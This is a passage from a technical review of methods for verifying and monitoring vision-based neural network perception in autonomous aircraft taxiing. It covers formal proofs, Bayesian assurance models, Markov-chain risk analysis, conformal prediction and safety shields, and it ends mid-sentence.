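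Engineers can instead define the set by its physical cause. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) calculated how each pixel changes when the camera moves, assuming a flat scene such as a road marking or the ground. They tested a classifier that detects whether a runway is visible, trained on LARD images without robustness training. The verifier could guarantee an unchanged answer for only 16% of test images when the camera shifted by up to 10 cm, and for 1% when it rotated by up to 1°. The remaining images may include timeouts as well as failures, since the verifier ran out of time 178 times in the same team's tests on traffic signs. In either case, a developer could not claim that this classifier is proven to tolerate small errors in mounting the camera.

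Verifiers continue to improve. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN, which combines range calculations with splitting, took first place. They also tightened the rules for counterexamples, which must now satisfy the original input limits exactly. Earlier competitions accepted small numerical deviations, so one program could prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample just outside the input set. Rounding still causes difficulties because many proofs assume exact arithmetic, while a computer on an aircraft rounds its results.

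### Proofs that use an image generator

A taxiing system needs a proof about many images in sequence, at every position the aircraft might reach. Engineers can easily list those positions, but not every picture the camera might take. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), there is no established way to describe the full range of real images mathematically. One solution is to replace the camera with an image-generating network.

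*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce images and another learns to distinguish them from training images. The generator takes the aircraft's cross-track error (CTE), its heading error and two other numbers, and produces an 8-by-16-pixel image. The last two numbers represent other variation, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. Connecting the generator to the taxiing network gives a combined network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels, few enough for a verifier to handle.

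The researchers divided the combinations of CTE and heading into 16,384 cells. For each cell, the verifier calculated a range containing every steering angle that a generated image could cause. The researchers used these ranges to work out every cell the aircraft might enter next, then repeated the calculation from those cells. The ranges err on the wide side, so any cell that passes is certainly safe for the generated images, but some safe cells may fail.

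If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10°, it provably stays on the runway, reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and remains there. The proof covers every possible sequence of generated images, whereas simulation can test only some of them.

The generator was trained on 10,000 simulated images of one 200 m stretch of runway, so the proof does not cover an intersection like the one where TaxiNet failed. The researchers left other weather and times of day to future work. They restricted the two extra numbers to between −0.8 and 0.8 because values nearer −1 and 1 often produced flawed images. To check the generator, they measured how far each training image was from the nearest image it could produce. This check can reveal training images that the generator fails to reproduce, but it cannot detect conditions, such as fog, that are missing from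 the training set.

The method also required a much simpler system. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) notes that the earlier researchers reduced the camera's colour images to tiny greyscale ones and replaced their first generator with a smaller network that imitated it.

### More realistic generators

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) removes the extra numbers and generates exactly one image for each state of the vehicle. This makes proofs easier and avoids unrealistic variation, but it leaves out real variation, such as a change in lighting while the vehicle is in the same position.

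Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, keep the variation but give each extra input a physical meaning, such as the lighting. A proof then covers a stated range of conditions, which engineers can compare with the ODD. They first search for failures, which takes little compute, and attempt proofs only for the remaining starting conditions. On an emergency-braking task with greyscale images from a GAN, the best earlier verifier had left 38% of the starting conditions undecided. The new procedure decided all of them, either by a proof or by finding a failure. With colour images and the new generator, it decided over 80%. For aircraft taxiing, they compared only the quality of the generated images, which was better than the GAN's. They note that the guarantee holds for the real system only to the extent that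 the generator is faithful.

*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) derives the generator from the geometry of the camera and of a known flat object, such as a runway marking, instead of learning it from images. It then trains a network to estimate the camera's position and orientation, with a proven limit on the error. The limit holds regardless of which airports or weather the developers photographed, but only if the whole marking is visible, the image consists only of black and white pixels, and the number of wrong pixels stays within a fixed allowance. Worn paint or a shadow across the marking could cause more wrong pixels than the allowance permits.

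## A Bayesian model of the taxiing aircraft and its perception errors

A proof that relies on an image generator covers only the images that the generator can produce. Asaadi, Denney and Pai instead built a probabilistic model that runs alongside the network and estimates, about three times a second, how likely the taxiing aircraft is to be within 2 m of the centreline.

The researchers call a statement such as "the aircraft is within 2 m of the centreline" an assurance property. An assurance measure is the probability that a model assigns to that statement. A property can concern the perception network alone or the whole aircraft. The researchers modelled the network in 2019 and the aircraft in 2020.

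### Predicting the network's error

The 2019 model predicts how far off the network's CTE estimate is for a given image. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts an unknown value from known values at similar points and also gives the uncertainty of each prediction. Suppose engineers have images X with known errors E, and the camera takes a new image x′. The prediction is a normal distribution with

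mean = K(x′, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ E

variance = K(x′, x′) − K(x′, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ K(X, x′)

K measures how similar two images are, and it falls towards zero as they become more different. In an invented example with a single known image, the network's error on that image is 0.6 m and the uncertainty before any data is 1 m. For an identical image, the model predicts an error of 0.6 m with no uncertainty. For a moderately similar one (K = 0.61), it predicts 0.36 m, give or take 0.8 m. For a completely different image, it predicts zero, give or take 1 m. That zero only reflects a lack of relevant data, so the uncertainty is more useful than the predicted error in an unfamiliar environment.

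Raw images have too many pixels for this method, so Asaadi and colleagues further compressed the features that the perception network extracted from each image and compared images by those. The network had been trained on images taken at noon in clear weather. They ran it on 5,600 images from clear and overcast noons and selected 600 of these to fit the Gaussian process.

On other images from the same two environments, 68% of the network's errors fell within one standard deviation of the prediction and 91% within two, compared with 68% and 95% for a perfectly calibrated model. The uncertainty was abnormally large for about the first 350 images of one run in clear weather at noon, yet some of the errors still fell outside two standard deviations. The researchers suspect that their 600 images included too few like these.

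The researchers also tested fog at noon and clear weather at 6 pm, neither of which had been used to fit the Gaussian process. The uncertainty rose noticeably in both. They report the 68% and 91% figures only for the familiar environments, so the results do not show whether the uncertainty rose enough to cover the errors in fog. The uncertainty could also fail to rise if the network extracts nearly the same features from a foggy image as from a clear one, because the Gaussian process would then receive similar inputs.

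### Why an accurate network is not enough

Suppose the aircraft is 1.8 m to the right of the centreline and points 10° to the right, and the network estimates both perfectly. At 5 m/s, the aircraft moves sideways at 0.87 m/s and crosses the 2 m limit in less than a quarter of a second. Whether it returns within the limit depends on the controller and how quickly the aircraft responds.

The 2019 model cannot represent any of this, because it treats each image separately and has no information about the aircraft's motion. Asaadi and colleagues acknowledge that the ultimate goal is to assure the whole system, but leave the connection between the two levels to later work.

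### The variables and how they are linked

The 2020 model is a dynamic Bayesian network, which is a probabilistic model rather than a neural network. In a Bayesian network, arrows join a set of variables, and each variable's probability distribution depends on the variables whose arrows point to it. A dynamic Bayesian network repeats the same set of variables at every time step and adds arrows from each step to the next.

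The model sorts positions and angles into a few intervals to keep the calculation small. In the table, ±2 means boundaries 2 m to the left and right of the centreline.

| Variable | Number of states | Boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| True CTE (m) | 9 | ±0.28, ±0.85, ±1.43, ±2 and both runway edges |
| Estimated CTE (m) | 6 | 0, ±1, ±2 and both runway edges |
| Estimated heading error (degrees) | 3 | ±3 and ±20 |
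| Outlier flag | 2 | no or yes |

The camera image is a fifth variable, which the model receives as a list of pixel values. Only the true CTE is unknown during taxiing.

Three arrows connect each time step to the next, and all of them point to the new true CTE. One comes from the previous true CTE, because an aircraft cannot suddenly move sideways. The other two come from the previous estimates of CTE and heading error, because the controller uses them to steer. The model has no variable for the controller, so it represents the controller only through its effect on the aircraft's position.

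Two more arrows run from the current image and the outlier flag to the true CTE. The image is evidence of the aircraft's position, and the flag marks images unlike those used in training. When an image is flagged, the model no longer treats it as reliable evidence. Asaadi and colleagues added the flag because they had found in 2019 that unusual images could mislead the network.

### Fitting the transition table

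The probabilities for the next true CTE form a table. There are 9 × 6 × 3 = 162 combinations of previous true CTE, estimated CTE and estimated heading error, and the table holds nine probabilities for each, or 1,458 in all. To predict the next position, the model weights the rows by how likely each previous position was:

Pr(next CTE = j) = Σᵢ Pr(j | i, c, h) × Pr(previous CTE = i)

where i and j are intervals of true CTE, c is the estimated CTE and h the estimated heading error.

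The table's probabilities come from simulated taxi runs and an initial assumption that all nine outcomes are equally likely. A simple way to include this assumption is to add one imaginary observation of each outcome to the real ones. If the simulator produced a certain combination 91 times and the aircraft then moved to the central interval in 60 of those cases, the probability of that move would be (60 + 1) / (91 + 9) = 0.61. For a combination that never occurred, each interval would have a probability of 1/9.

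They built the model from about 37,000 image samples, an average of about 230 per combination. The aircraft stays near the centreline when it taxis well, so there would normally be far fewer samples of the combinations that matter most for safety, where the aircraft is far from the centreline and the network's estimate is wrong.

The table is also specific to one perception network, because it reflects what the aircraft did when that network's estimates steered it. If engineers retrain the network, they have to refit the table.

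### Reading the image with decision trees

The model also needs a way to estimate position from an image. A Gaussian process required too much computation, so the researchers used 280 decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes/no tests to an image, such as whether a certain pixel is brighter than 0.6, and each result leads to another test or to an end point. The tree then calculates the probability of each CTE interval from the training images that reached the same end point. If eight of ten had a true CTE in the central interval and two in the next one, the tree would give these intervals probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

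An algorithm chooses the questions so that each end point contains mostly images from one interval. It measures the mixture with the Gini index, 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of images in interval k. The index is zero when all the images belong to one interval, and 0.32 when eight belong to one interval and two to another. Each end point had to hold at least ten images. A single tree is crude, but different trees make different mistakes, so combining all 280 works better than using any one.

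Engineers have long used a simpler tool, the Kalman filter, to estimate a vehicle's position from imperfect sensors. Asaadi and colleagues note that it assumes sensor errors scatter evenly around zero and that their spread stays the same across measurements. A perception network can break both assumptions. If it always places the aircraft near the centreline, its errors point towards the centreline and grow with the aircraft's true distance from it. The Bayesian model can learn such a pattern from data that contains it.

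### From nine probabilities to a command to stop

The assurance measure is the sum of the probabilities of the seven inner intervals. The model can also carry the calculation forward in time without new images or estimates. The researchers chose six steps of 0.33 s, about two seconds in total, based on how long the aircraft would take to run off the side of the runway after exceeding the 2 m limit. The probabilities in this table are invented.

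| True CTE (m) | Now | Two seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Left of −2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| −2 to −1.43 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| −1.43 to −0.85 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| −0.85 to −0.28 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| −0.28 to 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.28 to 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 0.85 to 1.43 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 1.43 to 2 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Right of 2 | 0.04 | 0.32 |

The probability that the aircraft is within 2 m now is 0.95, about the same as in the illustrated test run. The forecast probability is lower, at 0.67, because the aircraft is probably drifting to the right.

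The researchers decided that the claim of safe taxiing no longer holds once the probability of being 2 m or more from the centreline reaches 30%. The forecast probability is 33%, so the claim fails. The software then combines the assurance measure with a simple estimate of how likely the aircraft is to leave the runway, and commands it to continue, slow down or stop.

The 30% threshold came from engineering judgement about how to avoid leaving the runway without stopping too often. In decision theory, it is the right threshold if missing an excursion beyond 2 m is about 2.3 times as bad as intervening needlessly. That ratio may be reasonable for an excursion of 2.1 m on a wide runway, but it would be very low for one that takes the aircraft off the side.

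The threshold also has the drawback that complete uncertainty would not void the claim. When observations are unlike its data, the model spreads its probability evenly across the nine intervals, which Asaadi and colleagues count as an advantage. Only two of those intervals lie beyond the limit, so the probability of an excursion is 2/9, or 22%, which is below the threshold. The aircraft would carry on unless the software also reacted to the outlier flag itself or used a lower threshold.

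### Two networks from two training environments

The researchers tested the model on two versions of the taxiing system, whose perception networks had the same architecture but different training environments. Their industrial partners had trained one network on clear and overcast afternoons and the other on clear mornings and clear afternoons.

The taxiing system counted as detecting an excursion if the network's estimate was 2 m or more, and the Bayesian model did if it gave an excursion a probability of at least 30%. As before, sensitivity is the share of safe positions classified correctly, and specificity is the share of excursions detected.

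| Network's training environment | Test environment | Network: sensitivity | Network: specificity | Bayesian model: sensitivity | Bayesian model: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 7:30 am | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 am | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 7:30 am | 0.87 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
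| Clear mornings and afternoons | Overcast, 12:15 pm | 1 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Clear, 11:45 am | 1 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.8 |

If the aircraft were beyond 2 m in 100 of 1,000 images, as in the earlier hypothetical test, the second network would miss 99 of those 100 at 12:15 pm and the Bayesian model would miss one. At 11:45 am, the network would miss 80 and the Bayesian model 20. The network trained on clear and overcast afternoons would miss between 5 and 15 in its three tests.

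These are counts of images, and an excursion usually lasts several images. If an excursion spans six images and the network misses each independently with probability 0.99, it misses the whole excursion 94% of the time. With a specificity of 0.2, it would miss it entirely 26% of the time. Errors in consecutive images tend to occur together, so the true figure at 11:45 am is probably higher.

The Bayesian model detects far more excursions at 12:15 pm, but it also gives many false alarms. With a sensitivity of 0.8, it would wrongly report 180 of the 900 safe images as excursions. Only 99 of its 279 warnings, or 35%, would be correct. If the aircraft were beyond the limit in only 1% of images, about 5% of the warnings would be correct. An aircraft that stopped at every warning would make little progress, because one safe image in five would trigger a stop and the model takes a step every third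 of a second.

### Did the training environment cause the difference?

The experiment is too small to show that overcast images in training made the first network safer. It compares only one network from each training environment, and even two networks trained on the same images can behave differently by chance. The researchers also had no access to the partners' training data, so they could not check whether the two training sets were the same size or covered the same positions on the runway.

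The two networks were also tested under different conditions. All of the first network's tests took place between 7:30 and 10:15 am, while the second network's two poor results came from around midday. Midday images may be harder. Fremont and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this, since TaxiNet did very well at noon, but they tested a different network. The 2020 comparison also includes a test of the second network in clear weather at 7:30 am, a condition in which the first network was tested too. Two of the values for that test are marked as not applicable, probably because the aircraft never strayed and specificity could not be calculated.

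The result at 11:45 am is especially puzzling. The researchers describe all the test environments as unseen, but they define "clear morning", the second network's training environment, as clear weather from 7:30 am until noon, in steps of 15 and 30 minutes. A clear day at 11:45 am seems to fall within that range. Even if they left out that time, the training set would include times about 15 minutes away, when the light is almost the same. The network still missed 80% of excursion images. An unfamiliar environment is therefore a poor explanation for this failure, which also makes it a less certain explanation for the failure at 12:15 pm.

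Asaadi and colleagues suggest that the second network may have been biased in these conditions. If it halved every distance, for example, it would report an aircraft at 3 m as at 1.5 m. It would miss every excursion smaller than 4 m and never give a false alarm, which would produce scores much like those in the table. Engineers could correct this bias by doubling the estimates. If the network instead gave nearly the same answer for every image, no correction would help. A plot of estimated against true CTE would distinguish the two cases.

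Running both networks in all five test environments would remove the difference between the tests. Training several networks on each set of conditions, with equal numbers of images, would show how much of the remaining difference in results is due to chance.

### Why the Bayesian model scored so well

The Bayesian model scored much better than the second network at detecting excursions, and better than the first on both measures. Part of its advantage in the midday tests could come from its lower threshold for reporting an excursion, a probability of 30%. The network might also have detected more excursions if the researchers had counted any estimate above 1.5 m as a warning. A different threshold cannot explain the morning results in the same way, because changing a network's threshold improves either sensitivity or specificity only by reducing the other, and the Bayesian model had a perfect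 score on both.

The model's more important advantage is that it uses the image itself. It reports an excursion only if the probability is higher than the 22% it would assign with no information. At 12:15 pm, the network placed the aircraft within 2 m in nearly every image, so the evidence for an excursion most likely came from the 280 trees. In effect, the comparison was between one perception system and another with an additional source of evidence.

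The Bayesian models may also have had better training data than the second network. The researchers built them from the two networks' training environments. If they pooled those environments, the trees had images of overcast afternoons, which the second network lacked, and 12:15 pm is in the afternoon. According to one passage in the paper, the trees' images came from the environments used to train and test the networks, but according to another, the test environments were new to the Bayesian models too. The two passages are hard to reconcile without a list of the times and weather in each dataset.

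Asaadi and colleagues anticipate the objection that the comparison is unfair. They reply that they are checking a model of the whole system against the system itself, not comparing the Bayesian model with the perception network. This describes their purpose fairly, but the system's scores depend directly on the network's CTE estimates, so they do not show whether the model's success comes from its account of the aircraft's motion or from its trees. Testing the trees alone, and then the model without them, would show how much each contributes.

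The researchers are "cautiously optimistic" that the model represents the system reasonably well, but admit their validation is not exhaustive. They also struggled to get enough useful data. Their simulated conditions ranged from 7:30 am to 2 pm in clear or overcast weather, and they do not state how many excursions each test contained. A perfect specificity measured on 30 independent excursions would still be compatible with a true miss rate of almost 10%.

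### Tests on a real aircraft

The US defence research agency DARPA funded this work through its Assured Autonomy programme. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes tests by Boeing, Collins Aerospace, the University of California, Berkeley, and SGT, which then employed Asaadi, Denney and Pai. The teams used a simulation and a small test aircraft taxiing on an airfield. Their software detected an obstacle and steered around it, and stopped the aircraft when the camera's picture became noisy or obscured.

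DARPA describes the teams' tools together, so these tests cannot be credited to the Bayesian model in particular. But the 2020 paper confirms that the aircraft's system included a display of the assurance measure for the crew supervising its safety. DARPA concluded that the technology needed considerably more work before real use, including better coverage of hazards and more robustness to changes in the environment.

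Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) presents another design for the same task, using several different monitors built from conventional algorithms that engineers know how to verify. It also raises the question of whether the monitor in any such design is really simpler to verify than the network it checks. The Bayesian model's table of 1,458 probabilities would be much simpler, since an engineer can read it line by line. The 280 trees are much harder to review, and they probably contributed most to the result in the overcast test.

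### Keeping the argument up to date

An assurance measure changes from second to second, but an ordinary assurance case stays the same after the system enters service. Asaadi and colleagues want to combine the two in a dynamic assurance case, which would use measurements from operation to keep testing the written argument. Software on the aircraft would react to the measures during a taxi run, and people would revise the argument between runs, since its main purpose is to convince people.

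Denney, Pai and a colleague proposed the idea of dynamic assurance in 2015 for safety cases in general, and *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) applied it to software that reconfigures itself. The taxiing researchers and two more colleagues then outlined a system architecture for dynamic assurance in *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2020).

A set of slides with the same main title gives a rule for updating the risk estimates. In these slides, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, start from an event that occurred m times in N missions or simulated runs. Over the next k missions, they expect it about km/N times. If it occurs more often than that, they recalculate its probability from all the missions together. For example, suppose that the aircraft broke the 2 m limit in 2 of 1,000 simulated runs. In the next 500 runs, the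 engineers would expect one such event. If they observe four, the new estimate is

(2 + 4) / (1,000 + 500) = 0.4%

which is twice the original 0.2%. They then recalculate the risk of leaving the runway. If it exceeds the accepted target, the slides recommend that the aircraft stop operating.

Pooling old and new runs is sensible if the conditions have stayed the same. If the original runs took place in summer and the new ones in winter, the winter rate is 4 in 500, or 0.8%, twice the pooled figure. Engineers who use the rule would need separate counts for each environment to notice such a change quickly.

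The slides name the taxiing system as TaxiNet and show the forecast being used with a network trained in clear and overcast weather. The problem cases include a runway intersection without a centreline, an obscured centreline and shadows. Fremont and colleagues had also found failures at an intersection and when shadows were present.

Other groups have developed the idea differently. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, propose calculating, during operation, the probability that the assumptions behind a design-time proof still hold. This would suit the proofs based on image generators. Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, connect the assurance case to the software that people on the ground use to supervise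 a vehicle.

### A target for the whole taxi operation

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, return to the taxiing aircraft to study what safety specialists call practical drift, a gradual build-up of risk through changes that each seem harmless. For example, airport operators who want aircraft to spend less time on the runway might allow a larger distance from the centreline in good weather, or let the network keep control for longer before a backup takes over. Nothing goes wrong at first, so they make more changes. Raising the 30% threshold to avoid needless stops could start the same process.

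To detect drift, engineers need a limit to compare with the aircraft's record. Denney and Pai use an illustrative target of at most one departure from the side of the runway per million taxi operations. They divide this target among the events that could lead to a departure and the safeguards against them. The safeguards include monitoring during operation, a backup for the controller, a backup for perception and emergency braking. Engineers can then count how often each safeguard fails without waiting for an aircraft to leave the runway.

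The target is very hard to check directly. By the rule of three, engineers would need about three million independent taxi operations without a departure to support it with 95% confidence. The Bayesian model does not estimate the risk of a whole taxi run, because its forecast extends only two seconds ahead and concerns the 2 m limit. Estimating that risk requires a model that follows the aircraft and the network's errors from the start of the runway to the end.

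## Markov models and conformal bounds for the closed loop

A Markov chain can model an aircraft's whole taxi run. It consists of a set of states, such as positions on the runway, and the probability of moving from each state to every other in one step, which depends only on the current state. The dynamic Bayesian network that Asaadi and colleagues built needs live images, but a Markov chain uses a table of the perception network's past errors in place of the camera and the network itself, so engineers can calculate the risk before the aircraft moves.

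### From a table of errors to the risk of a run

In an invented example, the aircraft is at the centre of the runway, at its edge or off it. At each step, an aircraft at the centre drifts to the edge with probability 0.1. At the edge, a correct reading returns it to the centre, and a misreading takes it off the runway for good. Let m be the misreading rate, cₙ the chance that an aircraft at the centre leaves within n steps, and eₙ the same chance for an aircraft at the edge. Then

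cₙ = 0.9 cₙ₋₁ + 0.1 eₙ₋₁

eₙ = m + (1 − m) cₙ₋₁

Both chances are zero for n = 0, and each later value is calculated from the earlier ones. If m is 0.02, c₂ is 0.002, c₃ is 0.0038 and c₁₀₀ is about 0.17. If m is 0.30, c₁₀₀ is about 0.94. A network that reads 98% of edge images correctly can therefore lose about one aircraft in six over 100 steps, because the aircraft reaches the edge about nine times in that period.

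A probabilistic model checker is a program that does this calculation for chains with many thousands of states. Engineers give it the chain and a precise question, such as "What is the probability of reaching the state 'off the runway' within 100 steps?" It computes the answer instead of estimating it from simulated runs. Without a step limit, the aircraft in the example is certain to leave the runway eventually, however small m is. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* makes the same point about taxiing systems and considers only runs of fixed length.

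### TaxiNet as a Markov chain

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* applies this method to TaxiNet with the model checker PRISM. It sorts positions and headings into a few intervals and counts how often the network's estimates fell in the wrong interval on 11,108 images from an industrial partner. This is the table for heading, with the three intervals numbered 0 to 2.

| True interval | Estimated 0 | Estimated 1 | Estimated 2 |
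|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| 1 | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| 2 | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the probabilities for the chain. When the true interval is 0, the network outputs 0 with probability 0.675, 1 with probability 0.304 and 2 with probability 0.021. It is right for 70% of images overall, 96% of those in interval 1 and only 52% of those in interval 2.

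At each step, the chain draws an estimate from the table row for the aircraft's true state, the controller chooses a steering command for that estimate, and a simple model of the aircraft gives the next state. The researchers used PRISM to compute the probability that the aircraft ever strays more than 8 m from the centreline, which would take it off the taxiway, and the probability that it ever turns by more than 35°. The table's size depends on the number of intervals, not the number of network weights, so the method works for a network of any size. It also needs no image generator.

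They also modelled a safeguard that checks each image against rules extracted from the network. About 82% of the images passed. When an image fails, the system takes another, and it stops after a set number of failures in a row.

The researchers openly assume that the distribution of images stays fixed and that the test images are independent draws from it. The chain draws a fresh error at every step, although real errors often last as long as their cause. Suppose that in the invented example 2% of runs take place in light that makes the network misread every edge image, and that it makes no errors in the other runs. The misreading rate is still 2%, but only about 2% of the aircraft leave the runway, instead of 17%. If an aircraft left only after two misreadings in a row, the chain would give a risk of about 0.4%, while the bad light would still cause 2% to leave. Treating errors as independent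 can therefore make the estimated risk several times too high or too low.

### One table for each environment

The calculation is only as accurate as the table, which depends on the conditions in which engineers measured the errors. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found that TaxiNet estimated the heading interval correctly for 91.25% of images in a bright dataset and 53.87% in a dark one. They therefore built a separate table and a separate Markov chain for each condition.

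Pooling the two lighting conditions can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose the misreading rate in the invented example is 0.02 in good light and 0.30 in poor light. A table made from equal numbers of both kinds of image gives a rate of 0.16 and a 77% chance of leaving within 100 steps. This is close to the true chance of 78% for a run with 50 steps in each light, but the true chance is 17% for a run entirely in good light and 94% for one entirely in poor light.

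Watson and colleagues define a scenario as a condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps. For each scenario, they calculate the chance of failure from every starting state, and where the aircraft is likely to be if it has not failed. They can then chain scenarios together. The risk over two scenarios is the risk in the first plus the risk in the second from wherever the aircraft has ended up. They also derive rules that limit the risk when nobody knows the order of the conditions in advance.

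The method needs an expert to list the conditions and supply images of each. If the expert covers only bright and dark images, the resulting tables do not help in fog.

### Intervals instead of single numbers

In the heading table, the network never mistook interval 1 for interval 2 in 2,101 images, so the chain assigns that mistake a probability of zero. But by the rule of three, its true probability could be as high as 0.14%.

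Engineers can replace each probability with a confidence interval. If the network misreads 2 of 100 edge images, the standard exact method (Clopper–Pearson) gives a 95% interval for m from 0.0024 to 0.070. The chance of leaving within 100 steps is then between 2% and 47%, a range too wide to be useful. With 200 misreadings in 10,000 images, the range narrows to roughly 14% to 19%.

A model with such ranges is an interval Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a Markov chain with choices, such as a controller picking one of several actions. In the interval version, each probability can take any value within its range, and the model checker searches for the values that are worst for safety. The result is a lower bound on the probability of a safe run, which holds if the true probabilities lie within the ranges.

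The ranges account only for the limited number of images, not for a change of environment. Collecting more images at clear noons narrows the ranges, which makes the model less likely to fit other conditions where error rates differ.

### Testing whether the model still applies

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, add a check for a new environment. They build the interval model from data in the original environment and compute its lower limit on safety. They then collect labelled data in the new environment and calculate the probability that the error rates there fall within the model's ranges.

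For each position, the method starts by treating all combinations of error rates as equally likely, then updates this with the new counts. It draws many combinations from the updated distribution, and the confidence for that position is the share of draws that lie within the ranges. Suppose the original data give a range of 0.01 to 0.04 for the misreading rate at the edge, and the new data make rates around 0.03 most likely, with some chance of higher ones. If 80% of the draws fall within that range, the confidence is 0.8.

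The result is a minimum probability of safety with a confidence level, for example "with 80% confidence, at least 95% of runs in the new environment are safe". This is more useful than a pass or fail because the confidence falls as the new environment differs more from the old one.

Their main test was a simulated vehicle that had to reach a target using noisy estimates of the target's position. The original model guaranteed success in at least 58% of runs. In four datasets from the unchanged environment, every run succeeded and the confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten environments where the estimates had a constant bias, between 2.5% and 51% of runs succeeded, and the confidence was always zero. The confidence separated the two groups cleanly, but this was an easy test because the team left out smaller biases, where they could not conclusively label the environments as inside or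 outside the model. The task also involved no camera images. A second system, a car that must climb a hill, did estimate its position from images, but the team reported no results for it in biased environments.

How Peper and colleagues combine the confidences from different positions is a bigger concern. The theorem requires the whole model to fit the new environment, but the experiments report the median confidence over all positions. The intersection where TaxiNet failed takes up about a tenth of the runway, so the confidence there could be zero with little effect on the median. They mention the lowest confidence as a stricter choice, but found it too sensitive to positions with little data. Even the lowest value can overstate confidence in the whole model, because every position has to fit at once. Their main test has 576 positions, and if each had an independent confidence of 0.99, the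 chance that all of them fit would be 0.3%.

The guarantee also depends heavily on how finely engineers divide the space. Reducing the side of each square from 1.0 to 0.5 units raised the guaranteed chance of success from 0.036 to 0.9998, with no change to the vehicle. A low figure may therefore reflect a coarse model rather than a dangerous vehicle.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction attaches a margin to each estimate instead of modelling the vehicle. Engineers set aside labelled calibration images that the network was not trained on and score each one, with higher scores for worse estimates. For CTE, the score can be the size of the error in metres. With K calibration images and a permitted miss rate α, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and take C, the score at position (K + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new image with the estimate ŷ, the prediction is the interval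 from ŷ − C to ŷ + C.

With 99 calibration images and α = 0.05, C is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.8 m and the network estimates 0.5 m, the interval runs from −0.3 m to 1.3 m. It contains the true CTE with at least 95% probability for any network and any error distribution.

If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of having a rank between 1 and 95. This argument requires only that the images are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally probable. Independent images from one distribution are exchangeable, but one image in fog and 99 in clear weather are not, because the foggy one will probably have the largest score.

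Coverage is also an average over all images. If fog appears in 5% of the calibration images and 5% of the later ones, the intervals can miss the true value in every foggy image and still meet the 95% guarantee, as long as they contain it in every clear image.

The closed loop can break exchangeability even when the weather stays the same. A new controller, or a safeguard that changes the steering, takes the aircraft to different positions, where the network may be less accurate. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) distinguishes this control-based shift from deployment shift, in which the error rates at each position change, as they would in fog. A table of error rates by position remains valid under a control-based shift because its rows do not depend on how often the aircraft visits each position. The standard conformal guarantee no longer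 holds under such a shift, although corrected versions of the method exist.

### Shields for a taxiing aircraft

A shield is software that blocks steering commands that could lead to danger. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* combines a shield with conformal prediction. The researchers collected 5,500 camera images by placing a simulated TurtleBot4, a small wheeled robot, at random on a simulated taxiway, and used 15% of the images for calibration. The network classified each image into one of 15 states, which combined five positions with three headings. The robot could go straight, left or right.

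They first built a shield for a robot that always knows its true state. For each state and command, PRISM calculated the lowest possible chance of failure within five steps, and the shield allowed the command if this chance was below a limit λ. The conformal version of the network output a set of possible states instead of one, and the shield allowed a command only if it was acceptable in all of them. If the set includes a position near the left edge and one near the right edge, there may be no command that is acceptable in both. In that case, the robot has to stop or hand over control.

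Raising the coverage from 95% to 99% or 99.5% made the sets larger, so fewer robots left the taxiway but more got stuck. Compared with an ordinary shield that relied on the network's single estimate, more runs succeeded at 95% coverage but fewer at 99% and 99.5%.

The proven guarantee is much weaker than the design suggests. It applies only to a robot with perfect perception, and even then it limits the chance of failure over n steps to 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. For λ = 0.1 and 30 steps, the longest runs in the study, the limit is 96%. The study leaves both the single-command and whole-run guarantees for imperfect perception to future work. One obstacle is that the calibration images came from random placements, while the shield changes where the robot goes.

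Scarbro and Mangal replaced the conformal sets with intervals for the error rates and a memory of past readings. Their shield keeps a range of probabilities for each state and updates it after each step. In an example from their paper, the probability of state 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the only alternative is state 2. The network then gives a reading that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the lowest possible new probability of state 1 is

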